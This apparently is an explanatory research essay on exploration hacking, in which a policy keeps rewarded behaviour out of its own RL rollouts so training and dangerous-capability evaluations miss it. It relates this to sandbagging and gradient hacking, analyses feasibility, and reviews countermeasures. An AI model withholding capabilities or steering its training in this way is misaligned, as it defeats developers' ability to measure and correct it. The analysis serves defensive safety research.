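This possibility matters most when developers draw conclusions from what training fails to find, such as when they use reinforcement learning to check whether a model can do something dangerous. If the reward stays flat, the model may lack the ability, or it may have it and never show it. Jang and colleagues deliberately built models to resist training, and these models succeeded in some settings. However, monitoring exposed them, and training on good examples quickly restored the missing ability. The frontier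 models tested in the study could reason about such resistance but did not pursue it on their own.

### The two conditions

The formal definition starts from a target region Π*, the set of policies that the developer hopes training will reach. This could be every policy whose expected reward is above some level. For a prompt x, the target rollouts are those that some policy in the region produces with probability at least α:

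T*(x) = { τ : max over π in Π* of π(τ | x) ≥ α }

A policy outside the region is exploration hacking if it meets two conditions:

1. **Systematic under-sampling.** On a non-negligible part of the training prompts, the policy produces target rollouts with extremely low probability, so the updates hardly ever push it towards the region.
2. **Latent capability.** The policy could produce such rollouts. Either it is reasonably likely to do so on a prompt with a similar meaning, or a policy with nearby parameters is reasonably likely to do so on all the prompts in question.

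Suppose Room C holds a reward of 10, Room A 1 and Room B 0.5, and the target region contains every policy with an expected reward of at least 5. The choice of α then needs some care, because the region includes a policy that opens door A half the time and door C the other half, for an average reward of 5.5. With α at 0.5, visits to Room A would count as target rollouts, so an agent that always went there would not be under-sampling them. With α at 0.9, only visits to Room C count, and the final policy goes there once in a million episodes.

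The informal definition requires a strategy, but neither formal condition mentions one. An agent with no goal concerning its own training could meet both.

### Poor exploration, sandbagging and gradient hacking

Ordinary poor exploration also keeps good behaviour out of the data, but only because the behaviour is hard to find or the training is badly set up. Brown, Kirch and colleagues (2026) list five conditions that must hold for reinforcement learning to remove an unwanted behaviour. Training must include situations that bring the behaviour out, the agent must sometimes do something else, the difference must affect the reward, the reward must change the policy, and the change must carry over to other situations. Any of these conditions can fail without the agent acting strategically.

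They therefore call exploration hacking "slightly fuzzy and ill-defined" and study any unwanted behaviour that survives training, whatever the agent knows. This makes sense for a developer who wants to repair a training run, since the gradient is the same whether the gaps in exploration are accidental or strategic. But the cause affects where a developer should expect those gaps, because a strategic policy would leave them where training threatened its goals, while accidental gaps can be anywhere.

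Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. It overlaps with exploration hacking when the test itself includes reinforcement learning, but a policy that sandbags on an ordinary test receives no updates that reinforce better answers. Exploration hacking also does not always lower the score. If Rooms A and C gave the same reward, an agent could avoid Room C without losing any reward.

Gradient hacking works through the network's computation instead of its training data. In *Gradient hacking*, Hubinger (2019) uses the term for a system with its own objective that acts to make gradient descent update it in a particular way. In one example, the system would fail badly if its objective changed, so the gradient would point away from changing it. This could in principle happen with a fixed dataset, where exploration hacking is impossible, but it looks much harder than exploration hacking,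 which only requires a policy to leave some behavior out of its training data. One commenter objects that the system would start to fail only after some threshold of change, and that ordinary updates could carry it past that threshold.

### The argument and its weak points

The argument that a policy could do this has four steps:

1. On-policy updates directly reinforce only behaviour that appears in the rollouts.
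2. The policy's own probabilities largely determine what appears there.
3. A policy could understand this, know which behaviour training would reinforce, and have a goal that the reinforcement would threaten.
4. Such a policy could make the behaviour so unlikely that training almost never sampled it.

Training would then leave the behaviour roughly as it was. The first two steps describe how on-policy learning works, although the qualifiers "directly" and "largely" matter.

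Developers can add randomness when they sample. A sampling temperature of 2, for example, replaces each probability by its square root and rescales the results to add up to one. In the last phase of the hall example, this would raise the probability of door C from 0.000001 to about 0.0009, or about 91 visits in 100,000 episodes. But if the rewarded behaviour needed three such choices in a row, it would still occur less than once in a billion episodes. *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* (2025), an analysis by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, points out that randomness helps when high-reward actions resemble the ones the policy already takes, but that a policy can avoid very different actions even with a lot of randomness.

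The policy would also have to be extremely reliable. DeepSeek-R1-Zero produced about 5.3 million answers in training. If each were an opportunity to show the withheld behaviour, a policy would need to keep the behaviour's probability below about one in 50 million per answer to have a 90% chance of never showing it.

But a single success would not necessarily undo the avoidance. Many algorithms limit how far one batch can change a probability, which, as Brown and colleagues point out, limits the effect of a rare slip. Suppose each visit to Room C raised the probability of choosing door C by 28%, the looser limit tested in *DAPO*. Raising that probability from one in a million to 1% would take 38 visits and, on average, about 4.6 million episodes.

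That calculation assumes that each success affects only the behaviour that succeeded. Redwood Research's *Notes on countermeasures for exploration hacking (aka sandbagging)* (2025) considers the possibility that reinforcing one withheld behaviour makes others more likely. Training would then sample and reinforce some of those, and a few mistakes by the policy could end the withholding altogether. This depends on whether the update weakens a general tendency to withhold or only changes what the policy does on one kind of input, which nobody can yet predict.

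The third step demands the most from the policy. Jang and colleagues divide the requirements into five, each of which presupposes the ones before it:

- awareness of being in training, and that scores lead to updates
- a tendency to reason strategically about this
- the ability to find a plan that would work
- a tendency to act on the plan consistently
- success in keeping the behaviour up while the updates continue

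A language model normally carries no memory from one rollout to the next, so it would have to reach the same decision afresh each time. It would also need to know what to avoid. An agent that has no idea which door leads to the reward of 10 cannot single out that door, and may open it by accident. Exploration hacking is therefore easier for abilities that a policy already has than for those it has yet to learn. (A policy that deliberately avoided learning something new would fit the informal definition but fail the condition of latent capability.)

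A policy controls its rollouts much better than it controls its weights. Training on other tasks changes shared parameters, which could make a withheld behaviour more or less likely even if the policy never samples it. A penalty for moving away from the initial model would help preserve the avoidance if the initial model already avoided the behaviour.

The argument shows that exploration hacking is possible and suggests which conditions favour it: a policy that already has the ability, a behaviour that random variation seldom produces, and updates that don't carry over. It gives no reason to think that training will produce a policy with the necessary goal.

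### How similar a prompt, and how near a policy?

The latent capability condition is meant to distinguish models that don't do something from models that can't. Jang and colleagues describe its two tests as possible heuristics and invite improvements. Both tests are flawed because ordinary models can pass them easily.

Language models often respond very differently to prompts that mean the same thing. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, cites earlier work that found accuracy gaps of up to 76 percentage points between equivalent prompt formats that differed only in details such as spacing and capitalization. Larger models are not reliably more consistent. In one family, the standard deviation across prompts rose slightly, from 0.133 in the 7-billion-parameter version to 0.156 in the 70-billion-parameter version.

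Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer an explanation. If h₀ and h₁ are a network's internal representations of two prompts, then for small differences

|log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀)| ≤ ‖∇ log π(y | h₀)‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

approximately, where y is the next token. An image classifier they examined mostly drew pictures of the same class together as it processed them. The language models did the opposite with prompts of the same meaning. In one with 3 billion parameters, the distance between representations grew from almost 0 to about 70 across the layers. The bound therefore stays loose, and the probabilities of the correct answer can differ widely. The models had at most 4 billion parameters, but together with the larger gaps in Sadrieh's review, this is good evidence that success on a reworded prompt doesn't reveal a strategy.

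"Nearby" is also hard to define. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added random noise to the weights of models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and measured how often this improved performance on a task. The noise helped more often in larger models. They then tried thousands of such changes, kept the best 50 and combined the resulting models' answers by vote, which mostly matched or beat standard training methods, including PPO and GRPO. A large model may therefore have a better policy close by for many tasks that it currently does badly.

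The distance also has no natural scale. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 to each weight moves a 0.5-billion-parameter model a distance of about 112 and a 32-billion-parameter model about 894. A fixed limit δ would therefore be far stricter for the larger model.

These results may overstate how many nearby policies are real experts. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) left the weights unchanged and added a random bias to the model's output scores. This worked as well as or better than perturbing the weights on most reasoning tasks, so the gains can come from varied outputs, selection and voting. The formal condition is also stricter than a general improvement, because a single nearby policy has to succeed on all the withheld prompts.

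A different test would limit the kind of change instead of its distance. In *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) trained only one vector per layer and added it to the model's internal state identically for every input. Across 17 tasks and 18 models, this raised average accuracy from 62.0% to 74.6%, while LoRA, a standard method with far more trainable parameters, reached 74.5%. They propose that a model already had an ability if such a constant shift brings it out on inputs outside the training data, and that it has only memorized answers if it improves only on the training items.

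This is a clearer test of "could produce it", since a constant shift has little room to store a new skill. But the 18 models had 12.6 points of accuracy to gain even though nothing suggests that they had been withholding anything. The two formal conditions can show that a training run missed something the model could do. Because unused ability is common, showing that the model withheld it deliberately takes further evidence about its reasoning or goals.

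### Narrowing the training distribution

Like Room C, a region that a policy avoids throughout training is reachable but appears in neither the final-policy distribution nor the training mixture. If the policy starts avoiding the region partway through training, the mixture still includes the earlier visits, as it does for Room B.

A developer's claim that an agent behaves well on its training distribution may be true only because the agent rarely visits the states where it goes wrong. Suppose the agent goes to the coin in Rooms A and B but to the lamp in 99% of its visits to Room C, where only the coin earns a reward. If it enters Room C in 10% of episodes, it goes wrong in 9.9% of episodes. If it enters Room C once in a million episodes, it goes wrong in about 0.0001%. Its behaviour inside the room is the same in both cases. But under the first two definitions, its record on the training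 distribution is almost perfect in the second case, so the same behaviour counts as pseudo-alignment instead of a failure on training data.

An agent doesn't need a strategy to do this. If it earns nothing in Room C, ordinary training will teach it to open other doors before it has learned to behave well there. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a related effect in systems that recommend content. The content a system chooses can change users' preferences or drive some users away, which changes the inputs it receives later. The paper reports that some learning methods improved their performance by causing such shifts, so a system could score better because the users it served badly had left.

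### Training states from another source

The general remedy is to take some of the training data from a source the policy does not control. In the hall, the developer could start 10% of episodes inside Room C. The agent would then spend 10,000 of 100,000 episodes there, however rarely it opened the door, and the gradient for going to the coin would be about 100,000 times larger than before.

This supplies the state but leaves the action to the agent. If the agent goes to the coin in 1% of those episodes, there are about 100 successes to reinforce. If it does so once in a million, there will probably be none. The developer then has to supply the action too, by training the agent on examples in which someone else goes to the coin. With a language model, an outside source could provide the beginning of an answer for the model to continue, a few steps in the middle, or a complete answer to imitate.

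According to Redwood Research's analysis, training on such examples should bring out an ability up to the level of the examples or the level the model can imitate, whichever is lower. A model that still plays chess worse than a grandmaster after training on grandmasters' games was probably below that level before, but one that plays equally well may have been much stronger all along. Poor performance after training is weaker evidence of inability when people and models solve a problem differently, because a model could fail to imitate the human method and still succeed with its own.

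The main difficulty is finding the examples. Developers often use reinforcement learning because they can recognise a good answer but cannot write one, and no person can demonstrate a superhuman ability. Weaker examples may still help by giving reinforcement learning some successes to reinforce. Redwood Research also suggests training several different models together, each on the best rollouts that any of them finds, so that a behaviour would be missing from the data only if all of them avoided it.
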